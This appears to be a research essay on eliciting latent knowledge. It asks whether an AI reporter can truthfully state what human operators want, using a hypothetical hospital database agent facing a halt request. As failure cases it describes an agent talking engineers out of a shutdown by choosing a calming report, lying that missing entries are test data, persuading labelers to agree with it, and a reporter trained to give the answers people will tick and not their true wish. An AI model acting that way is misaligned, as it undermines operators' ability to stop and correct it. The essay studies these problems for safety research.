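If people knew what they wanted and always said so, an answer simulator would be a good substitute for a direct translator whenever the question was about the current wish and asking didn't change it. Most philosophers accept some version of the claim that people know their own minds. They generally hold that this knowledge is especially secure and that each person gets it in a way nobody else can. As *Davidson on Self-Knowledge* recounts, Donald Davidson wrote in 1984 that we presume people are right when they tell us what they themselves believe, want or intend, but make no such presumption when they tell us about someone else's mind.

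Davidson allowed that other people's evidence can sometimes overturn the presumption that a speaker is right about himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but comes to believe that she doesn't because her therapist says so. A different view, sometimes attributed to Wittgenstein, traces the speaker's authority to social convention. On this view, replying "no, you don't" to someone who says she believes it is raining shows a misunderstanding of how people talk about their minds. If convention were the only source of this authority, it would give the agent a reason to defer to an engineer who says she wants the job to continue, but not evidence that she does.

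Some philosophers think people have to work out their desires by interpreting themselves. In Lawlor's example, a mother, Katherine, is looking into her son's crib when the words "have another" come into her head. To learn whether she wants another child, she imagines holding a newborn and notices that it makes her happy. On this account, an engineer who keeps rereading the error log may have to work out whether she wants to stop the agent or is only tired. She can draw on feelings that the agent cannot observe, but the agent may know her habits better than she does. Critics object that someone who has to infer her own desires is alienated from them.

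The best-known psychological challenge to self-knowledge concerns why people make the choices they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passersby chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

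In another experiment, people read a portfolio about a woman, judged her in several ways, and said how various facts about her had affected their judgments. Observers who had not seen the portfolio were asked how such facts would affect their judgments. For how much people liked the woman, the two groups' answers had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but the readers' answers had a correlation of −0.31 with the facts' real effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. By that standard, an answer simulator would have little advantage over an observer simulator when the question is *why* the engineers want a halt.

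An engineer could be right that she wants the agent to stop even if she thinks the error log is the reason and the real cause is tiredness. Similarly, the people in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study knew which pair they preferred, even if they were wrong about why. Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know more than observers do about their own "emotions, evaluations, and plans". *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that skeptical readings of the study confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding.

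Later experiments have also suggested that people know their reasons better than earlier work implied. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants chose 100 times between two homes to rent, which differed in features such as size and traffic noise, and then said how much weight they had given each of nine features. In two versions of the experiment, these reports correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 with the weights that best explained the participants' choices. A sample of decision scientists had predicted a correlation of only 0.44. For choices between movies, the average correlation was 0.57. Paid observers who saw all of a participant's choices estimated the weights less accurately, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for movies.

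Morris and colleagues told their participants at the start to notice how they were choosing, which operators in the middle of a night shift may not do. The study's result may also not extend to every kind of choice. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (2024) examined how parents choose schools and found an average correlation of only 0.39 between parents' ratings of what mattered to them and the weights inferred from their choices.

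An experiment described by Nisbett and Wilson gives more direct evidence that what people say about their current state can differ from how they act. People with a fear of snakes looked at slides while hearing what they took to be their own heartbeat, which stayed steady when a snake appeared. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but said they were no less afraid. If an engineer sincerely says she is content while repeatedly opening the instructions for a halt, a predictor trained on her behavior and one trained on her answers could make different predictions about what she wants. The designer would have to decide whether "want" refers to what her behavior indicates or to what she says.

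### When people defend choices they did not make

Experiments on *choice blindness* test whether people notice when someone misrepresents a choice they have just made. In the first, in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other picture. Participants pointed out the switch only 13% of the time, and otherwise often gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

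The effect also appears with moral opinions. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of the answers people had written moments before. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of their original position.

Such changes can last. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) found that false feedback about people's earlier answers could shift their political views. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* reported a shift that was still present about a week later and was largest among people who had been free to make up justifications. On the night the engineers change their minds, the agent might therefore make them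 more attached to continuing the job by asking them to explain why it should go on.

They might also forget that they ever wanted a halt. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own opinions and shifted toward what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students gave their new opinion, while students in a control group remembered their old opinions accurately. If the hospital's engineers labeled the one o'clock episode the next morning, they might sincerely tick "no" for a moment when they had wanted the agent to stop.

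### What "carry on" is worth

The polite reply case is the reverse of the hidden fault case. All three reporters give 0.10 for the informed wish, because the count of failed records is only a display error. For the current wish, the translator reports 0.90 and both simulators report 0.10. The agent may know that the engineers' worry is groundless, but they still want it to stop. If its trigger were the informed wish, it would carry on against the wishes of the people entitled to stop it.

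*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that much of the evidence for choice blindness comes from people who notice that something is wrong but don't mention it. That evidence might otherwise suggest that the engineers don't know they want a halt. In the paper's first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of color photographs, and in 8 of the 30 trials the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected. They pointed out 56% of the switches at the time. After the experimenters revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, they correctly identified 84%. They identified 115 of the 138 switches that nobody had mentioned earlier.

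Ten of the participants never mentioned a switch, although they later identified as many switches as the others did. Nine of these ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. Several participants who mentioned only some of the switches had thought they had pressed the wrong key or the computer had made an error. An engineer who sees an odd count on a dashboard could easily make the same assumptions and write "carry on".

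Grassi and colleagues also measured participants' pupils, which tend to widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened more after a switch than after an ordinary trial, whether or not the participant said anything. The experimenters could tell switched trials from unswitched ones 65.5% of the time from pupil size alone, but they could not predict better than chance who would mention a switch. Pupil size therefore gave them some information about the surprise, which a direct translator needs, but no usable information about the reply, which an answer simulator needs.

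These results don't rule out choice blindness. When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 switches they hadn't mentioned, perhaps because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Identifying a switch afterwards also doesn't prove that someone noticed it at the time. Both experiments took place on computers, and people may have different reasons for keeping quiet when an experimenter hands them the wrong photograph.

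If the engineers know what they want but don't say it, the hospital may be able to improve its labels by asking each engineer separately, soon afterwards, and without showing the answers to a colleague or manager. An engineer who wrote "carry on" to be agreeable might then say that she had wanted a halt. Training on these private answers would penalize a reporter that had learned to predict the polite ones. A reporter that predicted the private answers would still be an answer simulator, but it would agree with the translator on nights like this one.

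Private questions are less likely to help the engineers recognize why they went along. Nisbett and Wilson cite experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses were present. The experimenters asked participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the others had influenced them, and they always said no. People who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. Participants may have been reluctant to admit this influence. But if the engineers and the onlooker also fail to recognize it, neither simulator would learn about the pressure from their explanations. The agent could still learn about it by comparing what each engineer does alone with what she does when the other is in the thread.

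## Does the original definition of the problem cover facts about a person's mind?

ELK began as a problem about diamonds and cameras, and Christiano and colleagues deliberately limited it to questions of that kind, a restriction they call *narrow elicitation*. The questions must already mean something to the person asking, and their right answers must be clear to anyone who understood what was going on. The model does not have to settle borderline cases, teach people new concepts, or even report important events that people have no way of asking about.

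Whether a camera shows what is really in the room is a narrow question. Whether two engineers want a database job halted might also be a narrow question, but it differs from the vault examples that Christiano and colleagues started with. They described those examples as questions about objective properties of the outside world, unlike questions about what an AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying".

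### Why the questions had to be plain

Christiano and colleagues describe their search for cases that defeat a training method as a game. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a situation where the trained model gives a bad answer even though it has the information to give a good one. The game works only if both players can recognize a bad answer. For example, "the diamond is in the room" is plainly false if a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake. But people could argue indefinitely about whether it is true if someone had replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, so a breaker who relied on that case would show very little.

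"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also says there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Nobody needs a fine judgment about whether people are alive and healthy while things are going well, because if that has become ambiguous, something has already gone wrong.

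This plan handles people's wishes indirectly. Christiano and colleagues consider "How good are the consequences of this action?" far outside narrow elicitation, so they would not ask the reporter that. Instead, the AI would predict what people in various possible futures would say, and the reporter would answer plain questions about those people, such as whether they had eaten and whether they were really as they appeared. Each person would then choose whom to trust with the next decision, usually a slightly later version of themselves.

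At the hospital, the same approach would combine an answer simulator with a direct translator. The agent would predict what the engineers would say about a halt, and the reporter would indicate whether the engineers had seen the error log and whether anyone had tampered with their messages. The designer would never have to ask about *W*. But this would fail on the night of the polite reply, when nobody has interfered with the engineers and they don't say what they want.

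### Seven signs that a model knows better

Showing that a reporter has given a worse answer than the model knows requires a way to tell what the model knows. Christiano and colleagues offer seven informal signs that a model knows something. They consider none of them necessary for knowledge, but they would take a case with all seven as compelling evidence that a method had failed.

The signs were meant for facts like the diamond's location. The table below applies them to two of the nights at the hospital. On the night of the blocked order, the engineers want a halt and a faulty reporter says they are content. On the night of the hidden fault, the engineers have noticed nothing, and the reporter says they wouldn't want a halt even if they knew what the agent knows.

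| Sign | Current wish, blocked order | Informed wish, hidden fault |
|---|---|---|
| The question is unambiguously about something in the real world, in this case and in the training examples | Yes, if the engineers have made up their minds | Doubtful, because it is about what they would want in another situation |
| The reporter's answer is very different from the better one | Yes | Yes |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | Yes, such as the failed logins | No, the engineers act as if all is well |
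| The model understands how people use the relevant words, even about hypothetical cases, and answers correctly where people can judge | Yes | Probably |
| The fact matters to the model's original task, so that different outputs would be best if the fact were different | Yes, because the agent forecasts what the engineers do | No, unless they will find out during the forecast |
| Some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact, and this improves its performance | Probably | Not necessarily |
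| In this particular case, that feature makes the model's output fit the real world better than a world where the reporter was right | Yes | No |

An example with invented numbers makes the last sign easier to see. Suppose engineers who want a halt have an 80% chance of trying the control panel again within ten minutes, and contented engineers have a 2% chance. Suppose also that the agent's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On the night of the blocked order, the agent forecasts 80%. This forecast has an average loss of 0.50 if the engineers want a halt and 1.58 if they are content. The agent therefore forecasts well because the engineers want a halt, and a reporter that denies this contradicts the agent's own forecast.

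On the night of the hidden fault, the agent forecasts 2%. Its average loss is about 0.10 whether or not the engineers would object to the fault if they knew of it. Whether they would object has no effect on what they do that night, and this alone accounts for almost all the missing signs.

The gap would narrow if the engineers were due to audit the records at nine in the morning and the agent had to forecast their reaction. But by then they would know about the fault, so the agent would be forecasting what their current wish will be at that later time.

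The definition of ELK covers the facts behind the informed wish more clearly than the wish itself. The fault is a fact about a database, and the agent may rely on it to predict how long the new records will be. The engineers may have shown their attitude to lost data on earlier nights. But the agent may never have combined the two, and the definition requires only that the model not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another, so a wrong answer about the informed wish may not violate it.

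A question about the engineer's current wish can also fall outside the definition, though in fewer cases. She may be half inclined to stop the job, with no fact yet about what she will decide. The first sign also requires the question to be clear in both the training examples and the current case. If some of the engineers who labeled past episodes took "stop" to mean "pause for ten minutes", the reporter has learned from answers to two different questions.

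### Bob, Paris and the number seven

Christiano and colleagues say they really care about the causal history behind the appearance that people are safe. In the ordinary story, people went on with their lives after the AI met their needs, and working cameras recorded them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture. The people on screen might be machines, actors trained to look happy, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. The last two possibilities are about minds, so narrow elicitation cannot exclude all facts about minds.

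In an example that shows the definition's limits, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says seven. Tiny machines in his brain caused this answer by shifting the electrical field in a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that attributes the seven to randomness, because people had no better explanation that the machines made false. The reporter can treat the machines like any other detail of brain chemistry that people don't understand.

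Then Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob says Paris. People can explain this by saying that he knows the answer and is inclined to be honest. But if someone has replaced the part of his brain that recalls such facts with a machine that makes him say "Paris", it is definitely wrong to report that he said it because he learned it in school, even though nobody can say exactly how a normal brain recalls a capital city.

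The same rule can sort the ways in which an engineer might stop wanting a halt:

| What changed her mind | What people would assume | Should the reporter flag it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent told her that the missing entries were test data, knowing this to be false | She learned a reassuring fact | Yes |
| Machines in her brain produced the decision to continue | She read the log and judged the job safe | Yes |
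| Machines in her brain tipped a choice between halting now and in a minute, which she would have made at random | She just picked one | No |
| The agent chose, from thousands of accurate reports, the one whose wording would calm her, for reasons no person understands | She read an accurate report and felt better | No |

Asking why things look unchanged can reveal more than asking how they look. In another example from Christiano and colleagues, someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, so it would be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. On the night the engineers changed their minds, they were content at midnight and again at two, but in between the agent had talked them out of a halt. A reporter would be wrong to say that they were content at two because nothing had happened since midnight.

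The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* later based a method on the idea of a normal cause. Researchers would collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is there, and find an explanation of how the predictor's workings lead it to predict that appearance. They would then check whether the explanation still holds in each new case. It would not hold for a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom, since a thief's careful work would be the reason the picture looked the same.

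Some of the Alignment Research Center's proposed test tasks already involve minds. One is to tell whether a language model has a character in a story scream because it takes the character to be scared or excited. An engineer's "carry on" could serve as a similar test, since she might write it because she is satisfied or because she thinks her colleague is keen to finish. The method would require a collection of nights on which "carry on" was certainly sincere, which the hospital would have trouble assembling, but nobody would have to find a neuron for *W*.

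An unusual cause can also be harmless. If the database's manufacturer called the engineer with a true and reassuring explanation, her contentment would have a cause missing from the collection. The method also depends on a precise notion of "explanation", which the Alignment Research Center did not yet have. The center also thought there was a good chance that finding the explanations would be impossible.

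### An operator talked out of a shutdown

The carefully worded report in the last row of the table is an example of what Christiano and colleagues call subtle manipulation. They put it outside narrow elicitation because a narrow reporter can separate the history that people understand from everything else, but cannot divide up the rest. People can't distinguish a clever plan that works for reasons they don't understand from noise. A more ambitious form of ELK might tell people whether something they would disapprove of had influenced a decision, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the kinds of training method they explored could achieve this.

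Their alternative assumes that manipulation is rare unless someone selects for it. In their example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement designed by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years later, the viewer thinks paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing about those five years looks wrong. But the viewer could have seen many other advertisements, and beforehand had no strong preference among them. In almost all of those possible lives, the later self thinks that filling the world with paperclips would be bad, and the exception is the one who saw the advertisement chosen for its effect. Averaging over futures that looked equally good beforehand therefore exposes the odd result, even if nobody understands how the advertisement worked.

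The method would apply to a shutdown as follows. At one o'clock an engineer wants the job halted. The agent could send her any of forty accurate progress reports, and she would have no preference among them beforehand. After 37 of them she would still want a halt, and after the other three she would be content. The agent sends one of the three. Her current wish is now to continue, and an honest reporter says so. But across all forty reports, the share in which she wants a halt is

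37 / 40 = 0.925

A designer who went by the average would have the agent stop.

The average can also mislead. Suppose only one of the forty reports mentions that the missing entries really are old test data. She would be content after reading that report but would want a halt after reading any of the others, so the average is 39/40 in favor of a halt that she would reject if she knew the truth. She would prefer the informative report if she knew what was in it, but she would have to read it to find out.

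Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar problem with air. If people slowly lose their minds in most possible atmospheres, averaging over atmospheres would make madness look like the proper result of human thought. So they treat the average as a presumption that a good argument can overturn, for example that one atmosphere is closest to what people are adapted to. They would not simply favor what would have happened by default, because that may include manipulation by someone else. In the engineer's case, the argument would have to be that one report contains a relevant truth the others lack, and someone would have to judge what is relevant.

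A related safeguard separates the person who judges a future from the people living in it. Otherwise an AI might find it easier to make people pleased with a result than to produce a good one. At the hospital, the judge could be the engineer as she was at one o'clock, before the agent replied. She would learn from the reporter what would happen to the records and to her own opinion.

All of this requires the agent to answer questions about events that never happen. Christiano and colleagues say it is very unclear whether people could put such questions to an AI, even with a solution to narrow ELK. They expect it to be fairly easy when an AI decides by considering many actions and predicting the results of each, as the hospital agent might when choosing a report, but much harder when another agent made the choice. If a contractor's AI wrote the calming message, the hospital's agent might know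 that the other AI had compared many drafts but be unable to say what any of them contained. Christiano and colleagues hope that the abstract reasoning an AI uses to predict a rival's success would also let it judge what would have happened otherwise, which they call plausible but far from certain.

### A forecast with no wishes in it

One sign that a model knows a fact is that some feature of its computation tracks that fact. A model that predicts people might have no such feature for their wishes, like the AI that forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology. Christiano and colleagues add that this AI's principles could still be translated into predictions about individuals, and that it should be good at predicting what particular people say. But if it represents the world differently enough from the way people do, training may produce a human simulator instead of the real translation.

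Suppose the hospital's agent has learned from thousands of jobs that a certain pattern of backup requests and staffing is followed by a halt order within the hour 70% of the time. "The agent's belief about *W*" could mean at least three things.

The agent's "belief" might mean whatever a correct translation of its internal state would give. But some complicated function of that state may match the engineers' wish on every night, even though the agent never computes it. The reporter would have to compute that function, and the designer would have to explain why it counts as the agent's belief and not the reporter's theory.

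It might instead mean a pattern in the agent's predictions about what the engineers would say and do in many conditions, such as alone, in private, or with the control panel in front of them. If people grant that an engineer wants a halt whenever she would act in every way like someone who wants one, the pattern may be all there is to know. A reporter could recover the pattern by applying ordinary human psychology to the agent's predictions. The reporter would then be a human simulator with much better evidence than any real onlooker has, and on this reading of "want" it would often be right.

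The agent may instead have no belief about *W*, only a forecast of whether it will be ordered to halt. A reporter that answered "they want a halt, 70%" would then be presenting that forecast as a claim about the operators' state of mind. The order could come even if nobody wanted it, since hospital policy might require a halt after three backup requests.

Ordinary talk of "wanting" may also be a crude theory of what goes on in people. Christiano and colleagues consider people who blame flu on miasma, or bad air, and ask an AI that knows about viruses whether miasma was present at a party. If ten guests caught flu in the usual way, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes, because something real lies behind the pattern that people call miasma. If someone had poisoned each of the guests, they would like it to say no. They would not reject a method for getting such a case wrong,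 because the concept has too little content to support definite answers. "Want" is a much richer concept than "miasma", and people use it successfully every day. Still, the comparison suggests that a reporter should look for whatever usually connects what the engineers have seen with how they speak and act.

### When a concept has to stretch

Narrow elicitation is meant to let people learn the facts about a plan and then apply their own values to it. In *Robert Miles's Shortform* (2022), Miles argues that facts and values cannot stay separate. A training set containing only value-neutral questions, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, may be enough for an AI to learn people's present concepts. But people revise their concepts in sufficiently strange situations, and how they revise them depends on their values. The training set deliberately leaves out information about those values,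 so the AI can't work out how people would extend the concepts to new cases.

Charlie Steiner, replying to Miles, saw the same difficulty in defining what would follow if a mathematical truth were different. People want such a definition for planning, and planning depends on their goals.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* gives a fuller version of the argument, with an example from a paragliding event. The organizers had divided the pilots into licensed and unlicensed, but then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad with no local license. The organizers could sensibly have updated their categories in several ways, and they chose one based on the categories' purpose.

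The formal part of the argument starts from a hypothetical method that always finds a reporter that never outputs "yes" when the true answer is no, and that outputs "yes" in at least one case beyond those that people can label. People could add the new case to the training data, train again, and repeat. If there is always another case to add, the process would continue until it had settled every case, however strange. It would then have extended human concepts correctly without any information about human values, which seems implausible. The argument does not prove that no such method exists.

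Commenters on *implications of automated ontology identification* replied that repetition cannot create information, so an AI should become less confident as it moves away from its examples. They also replied that a reporter may answer "ambiguous", and a planner can then steer toward futures where the answer is a clear yes. They pointed out that narrow ELK already leaves out questions whose meaning is in doubt. There also seem to be many cases where people couldn't tell whether the diamond was in the vault, even though it is clear what its being there would mean. One commenter took these cases to be the main worry.

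The reply is that an AI needs to know people's values even to tell when it should stop applying a concept to new cases. If surgery turned a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules, every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would make no difference that anyone cares about. An AI that had learned "healthy" from ordinary dogs would have to know what people value in a dog to see that mirroring it is a bigger change than turning it around.

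A training set about *W* records what the engineers wanted on thousands of occasions, so it contains a good deal of information about their values, at least about halting jobs. Miles's premise that the data leave values out therefore doesn't hold for this training set. But the concept of wanting the agent to stop may still have to be extended to new cases. Suppose an engineer wants the agent to stop copying records but to go on checking those it has already copied. Whether she "wants it to stop" depends on what the shutdown is for. If it is to protect the records, the checking should continue, and if it is to free an overloaded server, it should not. She may never have had to distinguish between these purposes when she gave her past ticks.

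### A wish as plain as a diamond

The examples above are borderline cases, and "the diamond is in the room" has them too, such as a diamond that someone has replaced atom by atom. Such cases don't stop us from asking where a diamond is. An engineer who has read the error log, typed an order to stop, and is trying to log in to the control panel wants the agent to stop, by any everyday understanding of wanting. If the agent has predicted her next login attempt from that wish, a reporter that says she is content is as wrong as one that says a stolen diamond is still on its pedestal.

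An agent's beliefs about a clear, present wish may even be easier to elicit than its beliefs about some physical facts. People already have rich concepts for each other's wishes, but they may have none for what a sophisticated thief does to a camera's circuits. An agent that learned to predict people from their own words may also represent wishes much as people do, unlike the forecaster that works from alien sociology. Experiments would be needed to find out whether real agents do this.

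The designer also doesn't need a definite answer about every state of mind. Christiano and colleagues can ignore borderline cases of human safety because a world that contains many of them has already gone wrong. Doubt about whether an engineer wants a halt is less alarming, since people waver on ordinary nights. But a reporter could answer "unclear" on those nights and still be useful when the engineer has made up her mind. The case for including wishes in narrow elicitation is therefore strongest for a settled wish that exists now and affects what people do, and weakest for the informed wish, even though that is the one that would protect the patients on the night of the hidden fault.

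## Can training on people's answers guarantee the right reporter?

Training on the labels doesn't guarantee a direct translator, even if the engineers' wish is settled, they understand the question, and every label is a plain yes or no. Friedl and colleagues prove this with diagrams that show what the agent can see when it answers and what the person grading the answer can see.

### Grading an answer

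A *causal influence diagram* is a Bayes net with added decision nodes, where an agent chooses something, and utility nodes, which score the result. An arrow from a variable into a decision means the agent can see that variable when it chooses. In Friedl and colleagues' main example, an agent reads a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and says whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the agent can make an informed guess. The developers have only the same report, so no arrow runs from the sunshine to the score.

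An agent is truthful if its answers are true, and honest if it always gives the answer it considers most probable. A football referee who follows a linesman's mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who overrules a correct call because of a mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes.

The theorems concern "robustly capable" agents, which choose the best policy however the circumstances change. For example, if the wind gauge jams at zero and another station's readings determine the score, such an agent stops repeating "no wind". No real system is this good, but under certain conditions, an agent that does nearly this well must have a nearly accurate model of its environment. Friedl and colleagues use this earlier result to show when honesty and truthfulness coincide. If the agent's observations settle the true answer, an accurate model gives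 that answer a probability of 1. Once the errors in the agent's own probabilities fall below one half, it ranks the true answer first, so its honest answers are true.

An engineer's messages and habits will seldom show for certain what she wants, so even a very capable agent will sometimes be honestly wrong about her. Rewarding true answers would still encourage honesty, because the agent is most likely to be rewarded if it gives the answer it thinks most probable. But someone has to know which answers are true, and the nearest thing to an independent check on what the engineer wants is her own word.

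### When the grader makes predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues say that a grader makes *learnable mistakes* if, given what the agent sees, the grader's most probable verdict sometimes differs from the most probable truth. They prove that every robustly capable agent trained on such a grader's verdicts is dishonest. An answer scores 1 if it matches the verdict and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is to give the most probable verdict. A robustly capable agent does so even when another answer is more likely to be true according to its own model.

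Suppose the agent is 90% sure that an engineer wanted a halt, and it knows that her manager will read the form. (The numbers are invented.) If engineers who wanted a halt tick "no" 80% of the time on such forms, and contented engineers always tick "no", the probability of a "yes" is

0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18

An honest "yes" would match the tick only 18% of the time, compared with 82% for a "no". But if only 30% of the engineers who wanted a halt concealed it, the probability of a "yes" tick would be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The honest answer would then score best, even though 27% of the labels were wrong.

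Yes-or-no answers can therefore stay correct despite a good deal of predictable misreporting, as long as it doesn't change which tick is more likely. But if the reporter had to give a probability, and training rewarded accurate forecasts of the tick, the misreporting would lower its best answer from 0.9 to 0.63. A better predictor also makes the problem worse, because it can identify the nights on which an engineer will conceal her wish.

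An agent counts as honest here only if it answers honestly in all circumstances. One that copied the engineers on forms the manager reads would therefore count as dishonest, even if it was honest the rest of the time.

### When the grader makes no mistakes in training

The other main theorem of Friedl and colleagues covers graders who are always right in training but would be wrong in some other situation. In their example, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples without error, but would miss the subtle faults in code designed to fool people. The agent might learn either to recognize correct code or to predict the engineer's judgment.

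The proof compares two goals: giving the most probable true answer and matching the grader. Throughout training, the same policies are best for both. An agent that matches the grader perfectly everywhere therefore performs perfectly in training, but it gives false answers wherever the grader would be wrong. A training method that might produce any agent that performs perfectly in training might produce this one.

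The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the training method is "indifferent" between capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Given this assumption, the conclusion is not surprising, and it gives no estimate of how often training would go wrong. The theorem would not apply to a method that reliably favored direct translators, even if that method used exactly the same labels.

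An online comment, *Strongly disagree that this reward signal is necessary or sufficient to solve ELK*, argues against treating perfect grading as a requirement. The commenter asks what existing knowledge rules out an AI that is rewarded for honesty, usually correctly, and learns a circuit from its model of the world to its answers. The theorem allows this outcome but shows that the developers can't be certain of it. That uncertainty matters most to someone who wants a method that works in the worst case.

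### The diagram for a wish

The hospital's version needs five variables besides *S*, *W*, *B* and *X*. *O* is what the agent observes, *A* is its answer, *L* is the label, *U* is the score, and *M* is whether the manager will read the form.

```
S → W → B → X
S, B → O → A
A, L → U
If the engineers label:   W, M → L
If an onlooker labels:    X → L
```

If an onlooker labels the answers, this case is like the weather example, because the wish affects the score only through behavior that the onlooker sees. But when the engineers do the labeling, the wish itself directly affects the label, so their labels can expose an observer simulator.

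If *W* were the only influence on *L*, and the engineers ticked correctly in every possible situation, there would be no mistakes to copy, so neither theorem would apply. But *M* also influences *L*. If the manager read none of the training forms, every label might be correct, but an answer simulator would still deny the engineers' wish whenever it predicted an answer that the manager would read.

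Friedl and colleagues assume that graders sincerely report their best guess. An engineer who hides her wish from a manager doesn't do this, but the proofs don't depend on sincerity. They require only a mismatch between the label and the truth, whatever its cause.

Some of their other assumptions are less secure when the question is about a wish:

- The best policy has to depend on the circumstances. It does here, because "no" is the better guess on a quiet night and "yes" on a night full of alarms.
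- The agent's answer must not affect anything that influences the score. This fails if an engineer reads "you are content" before she fills in the form, because the answer may change her tick, or even her wish.
- The agent and the developers must use the same variables, and each question must point clearly to one of them. This fails if the agent forecasts the engineers without representing their wishes, or if "want" has more than one meaning.

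The hospital could protect the second assumption by sealing the agent's answers until the engineers have filled in their forms. If the engineers see the answers first, the proof about predictable mistakes, which links honesty to truth, no longer applies directly, although Friedl and colleagues cite a partial extension of the underlying result to such cases. The theorem about perfect training labels would still apply, since it requires only that a misleading agent could exist, so the main danger would remain. The agent would also have a new way to score well, by persuading the engineers to agree with it.

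### A slip on a banana peel

Yudkowsky's *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger* reached a similar conclusion about labels without a formal proof. In its strawberry example, the person with the labeling button slips on a banana peel and presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. No fact about strawberries explains that press, so to predict the presses as well as possible, an AI has to learn that they become more likely when there is a peel on the floor.

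A model of the button presses automatically takes account of strawberries, because strawberries cause presses, but a model of strawberries can't take account of banana peels. Given enough data and ability, the model of presses therefore fits the labels at least as well as the model of strawberries, and it fits better when there is a mistake to explain. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, the slip is noise if the AI can't see the floor and a learnable mistake if it can.

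Testing the two ideas doesn't help. If the AI makes a plastic strawberry and the person presses the button, the experiment supports the theory that "strawberry" means whatever gets the person to press the button. An agent at the hospital could likewise talk an engineer into ticking "yes" and take the tick as evidence about what "wants a halt" means.

Yudkowsky worries that the problem may appear only once an AI becomes able to model the labeler, after its designers have seen it behave well for a long time. The hospital agent models people from the start, so its designers would probably meet the problem earlier. But they would find it harder to use a rule he considers, which forbids explanations that depend on the labeler's psychology. The rule makes sense if the target is a strawberry, but an engineer's wish is part of her psychology, so the rule would exclude the wish along with whatever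 distorts her label.

### How clean do the labels have to be?

Christiano and colleagues don't regard errors in the labels as the main obstacle. They think it makes sense to look first for a method that favors the honest reporter when the labels are perfect. Such a method would tolerate some errors, but how many would depend on how strongly it favored honesty. Until we know that, it is hard to tell whether the labels are good enough.

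They suggest penalizing the reporter's answer only if a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative, rather than requiring it to match a person's answer. An honest answer would then not be penalized just for its wording. At the hospital, an engineer who had been undecided could decline to choose between "yes" and "no", so neither answer would be penalized. The rule would not help with the engineer who wanted a halt but firmly ticks "no" because her manager is watching, since her false label would look the same as a confident true one.

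Another suggestion is to train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. Christiano and colleagues don't mind if this makes people withhold judgment on most examples, as long as people can still label enough of them confidently. They have in mind error rates as low as one in a billion, and think a critic could help people reach that level of confidence on some questions.

An engineer probably couldn't be that sure of what she wanted last Tuesday. The critic might remind her that she opened the instructions for a halt three times, which could bring back a real memory or create a false one, as false feedback did in the experiments on choice blindness. The critic may therefore change the labeler's account of a wish by mentioning it, though it doesn't change a diamond by mentioning that it may be fake.

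Christiano and colleagues also propose finding the few training examples that do the most damage. The designers would collect unlabeled situations in which the two reporters disagree, and use a statistical method to estimate which training examples push the reporter toward the answer simulator's answers there. They could then discard those examples or relabel them more carefully. In the hospital case, the forms that the manager read would be an obvious place to start. Removing the bad examples would take away the answer simulator's advantage, but it would only produce a tie, as the example with 10,000 episodes showed.

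### What counts as a mistake about one's own wish?

These proposals assume that someone can recognize a bad label. That is easy if the engineer privately admits that she lied on the form, but harder if she sincerely ticks "no" for a night when she kept opening the instructions for a halt. Her answer might be wrong, or she might have been content and just curious.

Observing more of her behavior won't necessarily settle the matter. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and errors. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward function would fit, because some planner would turn it into that behavior,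 such as one that ignores the reward function altogether.

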